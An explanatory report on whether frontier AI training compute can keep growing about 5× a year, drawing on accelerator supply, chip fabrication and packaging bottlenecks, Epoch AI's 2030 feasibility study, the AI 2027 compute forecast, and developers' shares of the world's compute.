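# How long training-compute growth can last: accelerator supply, chip fabrication and export controls

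## Training compute and the chips that supply it

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication. Models trained with more compute and data have tended to be more capable, so the companies that train the most capable models (frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) keep increasing the compute used in their largest training runs. Almost all of this arithmetic happens on accelerators, a class of chips that includes Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium.

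Training runs have been growing faster than the supply of accelerators. According to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research institute Epoch AI, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about 5× a year since 2020. The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024. Over three years, the first rate compounds to a factor of 125 and the second to a factor of about 16. The first rate is uncertain, but even the low end of Epoch AI's 90% interval (4× to 6×) is well above 2.5×. Because every training run needs chips, training compute cannot outgrow chip supply indefinitely.

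### The compute in one run

The compute of a training run is the product of four quantities:

C = N × P × U × T

N is the number of accelerators, and P is each accelerator's peak speed in operations per second (FLOP/s). U is utilisation, the average fraction of that peak the chips achieve during the run, and T is the length of the run in seconds.

Suppose a developer trains a model on 100,000 Nvidia H100s, the most common accelerator of 2023 and 2024. Each H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16-bit precision, so the cluster's peak is about 10²⁰ per second. At 40% utilisation, it performs about 4 × 10¹⁹ per second. Over 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, that adds up to about 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

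The formula includes U because manufacturers quote the speed a chip could reach with no delays. *Transformative AI and Compute*, an essay series on AI hardware, lists this first among its caveats about datasheet figures. In a real training run, chips wait for data from memory and results from other chips, and they sit idle when a part fails and the run has to restart from a saved copy.

P depends on the number format as well as the chip. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* gives the rule of thumb that halving the number of bits roughly doubles the speed, so the same H100 reaches about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second with 8-bit numbers. Over the past decade, developers went from 32 bits to 8 or 4, nearly doubling the speed with each halving. Epoch AI sees little or no room to go lower, so future gains in P will have to come mostly from better chips.

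An Epoch AI analysis attributes about 40% of past growth in training compute to larger numbers of chips, 33% to longer training runs and 27% to faster chips. The analysis is cited in *How AI Chips Are Made*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank.

### The H100-equivalent

Chip counts are a poor measure of supply because chips differ widely in computing power. Epoch AI estimates that in the first quarter of 2024, Google took delivery of about 416,000 of its small TPU v5e chips and Nvidia sold about 551,000 H100s and H200s. Together, the TPUs had the computing power of only about 83,000 H100s.

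Analysts usually compare supplies of different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of sales estimates, divides a chip's peak speed with 8-bit numbers by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100e.

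Epoch AI itself calls the unit an imperfect proxy, and it leaves out at least three things that matter.

The first is number format. The choice of 8 bits usually makes little difference to the ratio between two chips, because most chips speed up in proportion as the number of bits falls, but it matters when one chip supports a format that another lacks. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, a set of specification pages from a semiconductor research firm, lists Nvidia's B200 at 9,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second. The H100 has no 4-bit mode, so a developer who learns to train in 4 bits gains a speed-up on the B200 that H100e does not include.

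Counting chips in H100e also leaves out memory. The H100 and the H200 each count as exactly one H100e, and the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, points out that they contain the same logic die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic. But the H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory at 4.8 terabytes per second, while the H100 has 80 gigabytes at 3.35 terabytes per second, according to SemiAnalysis. This makes the H200 clearly better for inference, which means running a finished model.

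H100e also doesn't measure how fast chips exchange data, although 100,000 of them can work on a single model only if they exchange results quickly. Epoch AI has since built an index for inference that adds memory and communication between chips. A November 2026 entry on Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that capacity for agentic inference (running models through long, many-step tasks) grew 4.6× in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6×. Training capacity may not have grown as fast, because training puts different demands on a chip. But better memory and better links can raise U in the formula without changing N or P, and a supply figure in H100e won't reflect that increase.

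### From wafer to data centre

Designing a leading chip takes a year or longer, according to IAPS. The largest designers are Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. All but Huawei send their designs to TSMC in Taiwan, which makes nearly all of the world's leading accelerators. Huawei depends on a separate manufacturing chain because US export controls restricted its access to TSMC.

TSMC makes chips on wafers, discs of silicon 300 millimetres across. It coats a wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, projects the pattern of one layer onto it from a master called a photomask, develops the coating like a photograph, and etches away the material that the coating no longer protects. It repeats this for each layer, and the whole sequence has hundreds of steps.

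The finest layers of an advanced chip need an extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. The machine projects the circuit pattern onto the wafer, while other equipment does the coating, etching and polishing. Its light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, compared with 193 for the most advanced machines of the older type, which lets it print much finer lines in a single exposure. A factory's output of advanced wafers depends on how many EUV machines it owns, how many wafers each machine can expose in an hour, and how many EUV exposures each wafer needs.

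A finished wafer holds dozens of usable logic dies. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*, a model of how much manufacturing capacity accelerators use, assumes a typical wafer price of about $17,500 on TSMC's 5-nanometre process and $20,000 on its 3-nanometre process (N3). It also assumes that 50% to 85% of dies pass testing. The share is lower for large dies, because one defect ruins more silicon.

The logic die can process data faster than ordinary memory can supply it, so designers place high-bandwidth memory (HBM) right next to it. HBM consists of stacked memory chips connected vertically through the silicon. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it, and it is the most expensive component of an accelerator. The amount per accelerator is rising fast. Nvidia's B300 carries 288 gigabytes, more than three times as much as the H100.

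TSMC then joins the parts in a process called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). It mounts the logic dies and memory stacks on an interposer, a base layer with very dense wiring, and mounts the interposer on a substrate that connects to the circuit board. This step also uses 300-millimetre wafers, so the industry counts CoWoS capacity in wafers per month. In Epoch AI's model, the mature version of the process succeeds 95% to 99% of the time. Each failure is expensive because the logic dies and memory are discarded with the package.

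These yields determine how many wafers an order of chips requires:

logic wafers = chips ÷ (chips' worth of dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)

If a wafer holds 60 dies, 70% of them work, and packaging succeeds 97% of the time, one wafer yields about 41 single-die accelerators. A million accelerators would then need roughly 25,000 wafers, or about 49,000 if each package held two dies of that size.

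Server makers such as Foxconn, Quanta and Dell mount the packaged chips on boards and build the boards into servers and racks with processors, networking and cooling. Data-centre operators, the largest of which include Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, then install the racks and connect the power.

Epoch AI assumes that an accelerator's logic wafer leaves the factory about ten weeks before the finished accelerator is sold, and that HBM and packaging capacity are used about eight weeks before the sale. CoreWeave, which rents out accelerators, said in May 2025 that it needed about three months from delivery to having paying customers on the hardware. By late 2025 it said this took weeks. A wafer that TSMC finishes today therefore becomes working compute in perhaps three to five months, provided that the data centre is ready. Epoch AI estimates that building a gigawatt-scale data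 centre takes about two years.

### Stock and flow

The 2.5× figure describes the computing power that designers sell each quarter, but training runs draw on all the accumulated computing power that still works. Quarterly sales and this installed total can grow at different rates for a while, as they have recently.

Each year, the stock grows by a factor of 1 plus the ratio of that year's sales to the stock at the start of the year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025, so sales that year were twice the starting stock. If sales then grow 2.5× a year, the stock grows about 2.67× in the first year, 2.56× in the second and 2.52× in the third.

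If sales grow 2.5× a year, growth in the total stock must eventually settle at 2.5× a year too. When sales multiply by g every year, last year's sales were 1/g of this year's, the year before's were 1/g², and the whole series adds up to this year's sales times g/(g − 1). For g = 2.5, that multiple is about 1.67. Because the stock becomes a fixed multiple of annual sales, both must grow at the same rate. Chips sold before the steady growth began become a negligible share of the total. As an indication of how quickly this happens, Epoch AI finds that older generations of Nvidia chips tend to fall below half of the cumulative total about four years after their introduction. If a constant fraction of the stock wears out each year, the multiple is smaller but the long-run growth rate is the same.

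Epoch AI estimates that the total stock of AI computing power grew about 3.3× a year from 2022 to the start of 2026. The stock has been growing faster than sales because sales surged in 2023, at a rate of roughly 6× a year, to far above what had accumulated before. The effect of that surge is now running out, so if sales keep growing at 2.5× a year, the stock's growth will slow toward that rate.

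Chips add to operating compute only once they are installed. Designers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of these were in operation if installation takes three months, and about 12 million if it takes six. If the stock of chips sold triples every year, each additional three months of delay reduces operating compute by about a quarter. A constant delay doesn't affect the growth rate, so shortening it gives a one-time gain.

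### How runs can outgrow supply

The compute formula turns into a statement about supply with one substitution. Call the world's operating AI compute W. One frontier developer uses a share s of it, whether it owns or rents the chips, and gives a fraction f of what it uses to its largest training run. The rest goes to experiments, smaller runs and inference for customers, all of which count towards a developer's compute in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. The peak speed of the cluster, N × P, then equals W × s × f, and

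C = W × s × f × T × U

Comparing one year's largest run with the previous year's gives:

growth of the largest run = growth of world compute × change in the developer's share × change in the fraction given to one run × change in run length × change in utilisation

This is an accounting identity, so it always holds, but people disagree about how each term will move. Better chips have no separate term because world compute already includes them. If W is in H100e, which uses 8-bit speeds, U must also be measured against the 8-bit peak, and the run on 100,000 H100s has a utilisation of 20% rather than 40%. On this measure, a developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit training without other losses gets a one-time doubling of U.

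An example with invented round numbers shows how the compute used in a training run can grow 5× a year while world compute grows 2.5×. World compute starts at 10 million H100e, and run length and utilisation stay constant. The developer's share of world compute doubles one year, the fraction of that share used in one run doubles the next, and the two continue to alternate. The run's compute therefore grows by 2.5 × 2 = 5× each year.

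| Year | World compute (million H100e) | Developer's share | Fraction in one run | Largest run (million H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5% | 10% | 0.05 |
| 1 | 25 | 10% | 10% | 0.25 |
| 2 | 62.5 | 10% | 20% | 1.25 |
| 3 | 156 | 20% | 20% | 6.25 |
| 4 | 391 | 20% | 40% | 31 |
| 5 | 977 | 40% | 40% | 156 |

The largest training run grows 5× every year, and its share of the world's accelerators doubles each year. That share rises from 0.5% in year 0 to 16% in year 5, and the growth appears sustainable over that period. The share reaches 64% in year 7, and in year 8 the run would need 128%, which is more accelerators than exist.

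The trend would almost certainly end earlier than that. Three equally matched developers cannot each have 40% of the world's compute. A developer that puts 80% of its chips into one run has few left to serve the customers who pay for them, or to do the research it needs to decide what to train. If both terms in the table stop at 40%, growth drops from 5× to 2.5× in year 6. If they level off gradually, growth falls over several years.

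The other two terms, utilisation and run length, can delay this only a little. Utilisation cannot exceed 100%, so a developer at 40% of its true peak has at most a factor of 2.5 left, enough to make up for the missing doubling for about sixteen months. Run length has no hard limit, but a long run ties a developer to the cluster it had at the start. If the developer's compute grows 4× a year, the total compute of a run that must end on a given date is proportional to T × 4^(−T), where T is the run's length in years. This peaks at a little under nine months, and a run started earlier than that would finish with less total compute. At 2.5× a year the best length is about thirteen months, so slower growth in supply would justify somewhat longer runs.

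The actual position at the end of 2025 was close to the early rows of the table. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100e, or 10% to 15% of the world's operating compute. A run on 100,000 H100s would have used about 6% of OpenAI's compute and about 0.6% of the 16 million H100e in operation worldwide. A run that used every accelerator on Earth would have been 160 times as large, and annual doubling would reach that size in a little over seven years.

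OpenAI's compute grew about 4× a year through 2025 while the world's stock grew about 3×, so its share rose by about a third each year. For training compute to grow 5× a year, the remaining terms in the identity (the fraction of compute used in one run, the run's length and its utilisation) together had to contribute another 1.25×. This rough calculation combines one company's record with a trend across several, and Epoch AI cautions that data on closed models are thin after early 2025. It suggests that the world's growing stock still accounted for most of the growth in training compute in 2025. If the stock's growth slows from 3× to 2.5× a year, the other terms, including the company's share, will together have to grow 2× a year instead of about 1.7× to sustain 5×, and they have less room to grow each year.

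## The view that supply allows growth to continue until 2030

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (August 2024) examined whether physical limits would stop the growth of training compute this decade. It estimated that growth at about 4× a year and concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, roughly what that rate would produce, would likely be feasible by 2030. Such a run would use 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, which used about 10,000 times as much as GPT-2 did in 2019.

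The conclusion is only about whether a run of that size is feasible. Epoch AI left open whether anyone would pay for the chips, which would cost on the order of $200 billion. It estimated the largest run that each of four constraints (chips, power, data and latency) would allow in 2030, then combined the estimates. Its ranges are 80% confidence intervals.

### The chip estimate

The estimate starts from output in 2024, when analysts expected Nvidia to ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s, up to three times as many as the year before. Epoch AI estimated that the world's stock of AI chips at the start of that year, including Google's TPUs and older GPUs, was equivalent to 1.5 to 3.5 million H100s.

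Packaging and HBM limited output at the time. TSMC was expanding its CoWoS capacity from about 14,500 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to a projected 34,000 at the end of 2024, and it planned to increase capacity by 60% a year through 2026. SK Hynix expected demand for HBM to grow by 60% a year. Recent CoWoS expansions had ranged from 30% to 100% a year, so Epoch AI assumed that the number of GPU dies would grow at a rate within that range until 2030.

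Logic wafers were much less scarce. Two million H100s need about 71,000 wafers, or roughly 5% of what TSMC's 5-nanometre lines could make in a year. Epoch AI still capped GPU production at a projection of TSMC's total advanced wafer output, but the cap made little difference by 2030.

Supply measured in H100e grows faster than the number of dies because newer chips are faster. Epoch AI assumed an improvement of 44% a year. If the number of dies grows by a factor of 1.3 to 2 each year, the computing power sold annually grows by a factor of between 1.3 × 1.44 ≈ 1.9 and 2 × 1.44 ≈ 2.9.

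The next step is to estimate the share of AI chips that one developer could obtain. At the start of 2024, Google had the largest stock, which Epoch AI estimated at 400,000 to 1.4 million H100 equivalents, or about a third of the world total. The study's general range for a single company's share is 10% to 40%.

A developer has to use part of that share to serve customers. Epoch AI reasoned that a developer should spend similar amounts of compute on training and inference. If it does so in 2029 and its training compute then grows fourfold, in 2030 it will need four units of compute to train new models for every unit it uses to run the 2029 models. Training would then take 80% of the developer's third of the world's stock, or about 26% of the stock, with a range of 16% to 40%.

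Epoch AI's median estimate is that 100 million H100e could be available for a single training run, with a range of 20 million to 400 million. Allowing for runs of two to nine months, the study's central estimate is that these chips could perform 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP, with a range of 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰. At 40% utilisation, 100 million H100e would take about 130 days to perform 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP. If TSMC gave all of its capacity at 5 nanometres and below to GPUs, and packaging and memory kept up, the compute range would rise to between 10³⁰ and 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

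### Why the overall answer is lower

The study's median estimate of the largest training run that chip supply would allow is more than four times its overall estimate, because a run needs all four inputs at once and the scarcest one limits its size.

| Input | Largest run it would allow in 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Power at one campus (1–5 GW) | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across linked sites (2–45 GW) | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
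| Chips | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Power is the constraint most likely to limit growth first. Epoch AI expected US data-centre capacity to grow from about 40 gigawatts to 90 by 2030. Other uses would take about 60 gigawatts, leaving 30 for AI. A developer that could use 26% of that for one training run would have about 8 gigawatts.

A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need about 6 gigawatts. Epoch AI got this figure by scaling up from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100s drawing 27 megawatts. The 2030 run would use 5,000 times as much compute, but more efficient chips (4×), 8-bit arithmetic (2×) and a longer run (3×) would cut the power needed by a factor of 24. The run therefore fits within the central power estimate, with little to spare.

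The data limit is the most uncertain. The largest known training sets in 2024 had about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and the indexed web has about 500 trillion. Training a model of matching size on all of that text once would take about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Larger runs would need images and video, or text generated by AI models, and nobody knows how well these would substitute for web text.

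Latency is a more distant limit. Training processes data in batches, one after another, and each batch takes a minimum time because signals must pass through every layer of the model and between chips. Larger models have more layers and need more batches, so past a certain size a run can't finish within nine months no matter how many chips it uses.

Epoch AI considered power easier to expand than chip production. Many companies can build power plants, and the US added a net 250 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity between 2000 and 2010. If developers get the power they want, chip supply becomes the limit on growth.

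### What 4× a year requires, and what 5× requires

A developer needs about 16 million H100e to perform 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in six months at 40% utilisation. Epoch AI rounded this up to 20 million and assumed that one developer could get a fifth of world production, so production would have to reach about 100 million H100e by 2030. That required about a twentyfold increase. Epoch AI estimated that faster chips would provide an eightfold increase by then, and the rest would have to come from making more chips.

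Chip sales are ahead of that schedule. Designers sold roughly 13 million H100 equivalents in 2025, and if sales keep growing 2.5× a year, they will pass 100 million annually in 2028.

But training compute is also ahead of schedule, since Grok 4 used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in mid-2025, about three times what the study's trend line gives for that date. Reaching the study's overall answer of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by mid-2030 would take growth of only about 3.3× a year from Grok 4. Growth of 5× a year would lead to 1.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP, which is eight times that answer and well above the study's median for chips. The study is good evidence that growth of 3× to 4× a year can last until 2030. For 5× a year, it supports only the claim that chips might allow it if several uncertain quantities turn out high.

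### How later reports restate the view

*AI in 2030*, a 2025 Epoch AI report commissioned by Google DeepMind, makes a similar forecast. It projects that, if investment keeps growing, training compute will grow 4× to 5× a year and the largest models will use about 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030. The hardware for such a training run would cost about $200 billion. Epoch AI expects the money to be available because developers' revenue has been growing 2× to 3× a year and spending plans at the time already matched the trend until 2028. The forecast for 2029 and 2030 relies on extrapolation. The report lists shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons for a slowdown, along with a change in investor sentiment and tight regulation.

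The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by an international group of experts, finds that limits on chip production are significant but unlikely to stop the largest models from continuing to grow at current rates until 2030, "if investment is sustained". It estimates that chip production could support a training run 100,000 times the size of GPT-4's by 2030, while the existing trend would reach 10,000 times.

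This mostly restates the 2024 study and adds little independent support. The 10,000-fold trend and the range of 10% to 40% for one company's share are the same as Epoch AI's. The figure of 100,000 is about twice the study's median for chips but falls within the study's range.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is also inconsistent about how much growth it expects. In its key points, training compute grows 125-fold by 2030 without hitting hard limits in energy, chips or data, but the main text extrapolates growth of 5× a year to roughly 3,000-fold. The first figure equals three years of growth at that rate, and the second equals five. Multiplying Grok 4's training compute by these figures gives about 6 × 10²⁸ and 1.5 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Epoch AI's 2024 study comfortably supports a training run of the smaller size, but its overall estimate is far below the larger.

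The condition about investment could matter a great deal. The same assessment puts the compute cost of current frontier runs at about $500 million and of next-generation runs at $1 billion to $10 billion. If revenue disappoints, companies may cut spending sharply, and growth in training compute would slow even if chips were available.

### The AI 2027 forecast

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) projected chip supply and training runs through 2027. It supplements AI 2027, a scenario in which AI companies largely automate their own research by the end of 2027.

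Dean expects packaging and HBM capacity to double each year. He divides this by 1.2 because newer chips are harder to make, so the total area of AI chips grows about 1.65× a year. He also expects each unit of chip area to deliver 1.35× more computing power every year. Together, these rates would take the world's stock from 10 million H100e in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027, or about 2.25× a year.

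The leading developer's compute grows faster than that, at about 3.4× a year, because its share of the stock rises from about 5% at the end of 2024 to between 15% and 20% three years later. It spends about 40% of its compute on training until 2027. Multiplying these quantities gives the size of each run:

| Model in the scenario | Training period | World stock (million H100e) | Developer's share | Fraction used for training | Training compute (FLOP) |
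|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-0 | Oct 2024 – May 2025 | 10 | 6% | 40% | 10²⁷ |
| Agent-1 | Jul 2025 – Feb 2026 | 18 | 9% | 40% | 4 × 10²⁷ |
| Agent-2 | Apr 2026 – Mar 2027 | 38 | 14% | 36% | 2 × 10²⁸ |
| Agent-3 | Mar 2027 – Aug 2027 | 60 | 16% | 24% | 10²⁸ more |
| Agent-4 | Aug 2027 – Dec 2027 | 80 | 18% | 20% | 10²⁸ more |

The developer makes Agent-3 and Agent-4 by training Agent-2 further. In 2027 it moves compute from training to research experiments, so its training runs stop growing even though its chip supply keeps growing.

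Dean only partly supports the view that supply will allow growth to continue until 2030. He expects a shortage of wafers to cut growth in chip production after 2027 from 1.65× a year to about 1.25×. If chips keep improving at 1.35× a year, the computing power made each year would grow only about 1.7×.

### The forecasts against the record

By late 2026, chip supply had done at least as well as these forecasts, while the known training runs had fallen short of Dean's.

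| Quantity | Forecast | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Annual growth in computing power sold | 1.9× to 2.9× (Epoch AI, 2024) | about 2.5× since 2024 |
| AI chips made in 2025 | 11 million H100e (Dean) | about 13 million sold |
| Total by the end of 2025 | 18 million H100e (Dean) | about 20 million sold |
| Leading developer's compute, late 2025 | 1.6 million H100e (Dean) | about 1.7 million (OpenAI) |
| Training run finished by mid-2025 | 10²⁷ FLOP (Dean's Agent-0) | 5 × 10²⁶ (Grok 4) |

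The record in the table isn't a fully independent check, because Epoch AI produced both it and the first forecast. The supply figures still agree well, and 2026 looks even stronger. If sales grow 2.5× in 2026, the total will pass 50 million H100e by the end of the year, compared with Dean's 40 million. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which supplies TPUs to Google, shipped 2 million H100e of TPUs in the third quarter, as much as Dean's estimate for all AI chips made in 2023.

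The forecasters also seem to have been right about which components were scarce. According to *Measured from the feed* (2026), a paper on the environmental footprint of AI video, the four largest chip designers used about 90% of the world's advanced packaging and HBM in 2025 but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies. The industry's move to 3-nanometre processes is likely to raise their share of logic dies considerably.

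Investment has also remained strong. Dean forecast $600 billion of spending on AI data centres in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI reported in 2026 that AI capital expenditure was already approaching $1 trillion a year, although the two figures may not cover exactly the same spending.

Dean's forecast looks weakest on run sizes. Grok 4 used about half as much compute as the forecast gave Agent-0 and an eighth as much as it gave Agent-1, which was due to finish in February 2026. Developers publish little about their training runs, so a larger one may have gone unreported. Dean rated his supply and distribution figures as informed forecasts. He rated his figures for how a developer divides its compute, which the run sizes depend on, as a best guess.

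In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take at least 200,000 of them, and probably more. Using 200,000 would have taken up 40% of OpenAI's GPUs, the same fraction that Dean assumed. A pretraining run 100 times as large as GPT-4's would have needed about 800,000 H100s for months, more than OpenAI's whole fleet. Meanwhile, researchers had found ways to improve models with less compute, so developers had less reason to use so many chips on one run.

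### Whether one developer could get enough chips

Accelerator supply is on track, so the weakest part of the case is the assumption that a single training run can use a large share of it. Epoch AI's 2024 study puts that share at 26%, which looks high for two reasons.

The study measured what companies own, but the biggest owners use many of their chips for work other than developing frontier models. Dean estimates that Google owned 21% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2024 but used only about 30% of its fleet to develop frontier models. That is about 6% of the world total, far below the one-third share that Epoch AI took as its central figure. OpenAI, which rents most of its compute, had reached 10% to 15% of the world's operating compute by the end of 2025.

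The 80% share for training is also a problem, because Epoch AI derived it by assuming that training compute grows 4× a year, which is what the study set out to test. The figure also leaves nothing for research experiments and treats all training as one run. Epoch AI later reported in *AI in 2030* that inference has received 60% to 80% of large developers' compute, which suggests a much lower share for training.

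Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* estimates that a frontier training run used only about 2.5% of the world's installed capacity while it was under way, so runs could grow faster than total capacity for some time. Epoch's 2024 study adds that a developer can put most of its chips into training when a new cluster opens and switch them to inference afterwards. This makes a high training share more plausible for a few months than as an average over the year.

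Epoch AI also argues that demand for inference won't crowd out training. A better-trained model needs less inference to reach the same quality, and evidence so far suggests that using ten times more compute for training can cut the compute needed for inference about tenfold. A developer using 100 units of compute for inference and 1 for training could get the same results with 10 of each. This is a good reason to expect training to keep a substantial share of compute, but about half rather than 80%.

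The table below shows what share of all AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2029 six-month training runs of different sizes would need, if they ended in mid-2030 and ran at 40% utilisation. Chip sales keep growing at 2.5× a year in one column, while growth slows to 1.7× after 2027 in the other, as Dean expects.

| Run in 2030 | H100e needed | Share if sales keep growing 2.5× | Share if growth slows after 2027 |
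|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP (the 2024 study's answer) | 16 million | 2% | 3% |
| 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP (4× a year from Grok 4) | 41 million | 5% | 8% |
| 1.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP (5× a year from Grok 4) | 124 million | 14% | 24% |

The 2024 study's answer, a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, no longer depends on its generous assumption, because such a run would need about the same share of the world's chips as Epoch AI estimated for frontier runs in 2025. Growth of 4× a year is more demanding but still plausible. A developer with 20% of the world's compute that put 40% of it into one run, as in Dean's forecast, would be using 8% of the world's compute for that run. Growth of 5× a year would require 14% to 24%, which is close to the study's upper estimate of what one developer could obtain.

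These shares are somewhat low, because some of the chips sold by the end of 2029 will not yet be installed or will have worn out. They also depend on long training runs. Epoch AI finds that frontier training runs have lengthened by about 1.4× a year since 2020 and would reach the economic limit of about nine months around 2027. But *AI in 2030* cites reports that frontier runs have settled at about two months. A two-month run needs three times as many chips as a six-month run, so growth of 5× a year would then take at least 40% of the world's AI chips.

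Competition makes such shares harder to reach. In Dean's forecast, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and China's frontier developers together use about 77% of the world's AI compute by the end of 2027, so their combined share could then grow by less than a third. If the largest, with 20%, doubled its share without taking compute from the others, it would use nearly all of the remaining 23%.

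## The view that growth slows when developers run out of spare compute

Frontier developers have been taking a rising share of the world's accelerators. In May 2026, Josh You of Epoch AI argued that they could run out of room to increase that share within a few years. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the world total, so its growth would slow unless production sped up.

Two forecasts from 2025 give other reasons for a slowdown. Yafah Edelman, also of Epoch AI, argued that larger projects take longer to build, so investors wait longer to learn whether they pay off. In *Slowdown After 2028*, Vladimir Nesov (2025) argued that the largest training systems will become too expensive by about 2029 unless AI has become a transformative commercial success.

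### How much compute the developers use

OpenAI is the only frontier developer that has disclosed its total compute over several years, measured in electrical power. The data centres it uses had a capacity of 0.2 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2023. Their capacity tripled to 0.6 GW during 2024 and roughly tripled again in 2025, to 1.9 GW.

To convert power into H100e, Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched Nvidia's recent sales mix. An H100 draws about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and networking. A GB200, from Nvidia's later Blackwell generation, draws about 2,090 watts but counts as 2.53 H100e. A megawatt therefore powers about 690 H100e if the chips are H100s, or 1,210 if they are GB200s. With the assumed mix, OpenAI's 1.9 GW powers about 1.74 million H100e. The company's computing power grew about 17-fold in two years, while its electrical capacity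 grew 9.5-fold.

Reported spending provides a check on the estimate from power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts OpenAI's $16.3 billion cloud bill for 2025 into H100e at the rental prices of the time and gets 1.64 million for the end of the year, very close to the power estimate. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, when spending implies 506,000 H100e and power implies 384,000. As a result, OpenAI's compute grew about 4.5× in 2025 by the power method but 3.2× by the spending method, which is hardly faster than the world's stock grew. Epoch AI prefers the power method because it needs fewer assumptions, but the evidence that OpenAI outgrew the world in 2025 is weaker than the headline rate of 4× a year suggests.

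The estimates for other developers are less direct. The estimate for Anthropic starts from an OpenAI memo to investors, which put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 GW. Epoch AI then adjusts for Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which probably use about half of that power and do less computing per watt than Nvidia's newest chips. The memo may overstate Anthropic's capacity, because OpenAI is a competitor and Anthropic's reported cloud bill was only 42% of OpenAI's. But two Amazon campuses built mainly for Anthropic probably supplied 500,000 to 700,000 H100e alone, so a total above a million is plausible.

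Google owned 5 million H100e. Epoch AI subtracts the chips that were not yet running and estimates that Google DeepMind used 46% of the rest. Google's cloud division uses about half of the company's AI compute, though part of that runs DeepMind's models. In its estimate for Meta Superintelligence Labs, Epoch AI assumes that about half of Meta's compute goes to the systems that choose posts and advertisements. The chips used by SpaceXAI (xAI's name since SpaceX acquired it) are easier to count because most are at two sites in Memphis, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2.

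The 2025 figures below are the medians that Epoch AI published in September 2026.

| Developer | H100e, end of 2024 | H100e, end of 2025 | 90% interval for 2025 | Growth in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 386,000 | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 4.5× |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 3.8× |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 5.7× |
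| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 4.0× |
| SpaceXAI | 203,000 | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 3.0× |
| Total | 1.47 million | 6.13 million | | 4.2× |

Anthropic's growth rate is the least reliable in the table, because its 2024 figure comes from spending and its 2025 figure from power. The 2024 figures for DeepMind and Meta rest largely on guesses about how their parent companies divided their chips.

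In May, Josh You estimated that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. In the September figures, the three had about 3.5 million H100e, which is 22% of the total if chips take three months to install and 30% if they take six. Including DeepMind and Meta raises these shares to 38% and 51%. With three-month installation, the five developers' share was 27% at the end of 2024 if the world's operating compute tripled in 2025, as the stock of chips sold did.

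### How long the remaining share would last

Suppose the developers' compute grows by a factor of d each year and the world's by a factor of w. Their share then grows by d/w, and the time it takes to multiply by m is

years = ln m ÷ ln(d ÷ w)

In Josh You's illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic together hold 20% of the world's compute. If their compute grows 4× a year while the world's grows 3×, their share doubles in 2.4 years and reaches 80% in 4.8. If the world's compute grows only 2.5× a year, the recent rate for chip sales, their share doubles in 1.5 years. A doubling time of 1.6 years is more realistic, because the installed stock will take a few years to slow to that rate. Epoch AI sees some signs that sales growth has slowed further since 2024, but they are not statistically significant.

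All five developers compete for the same chips, so their combined share gives an earlier warning. The next table shows when each group would reach 80% if its compute kept growing 4× a year from the end of 2025.

| Group | Share at the end of 2025 | World grows 3× a year | World grows 2.5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 20% | late 2030 | late 2028 |
| All five, if installation takes three months | 38% | mid-2028 | mid-2027 |
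| All five, if installation takes six months | 51% | mid-2027 | end of 2026 |

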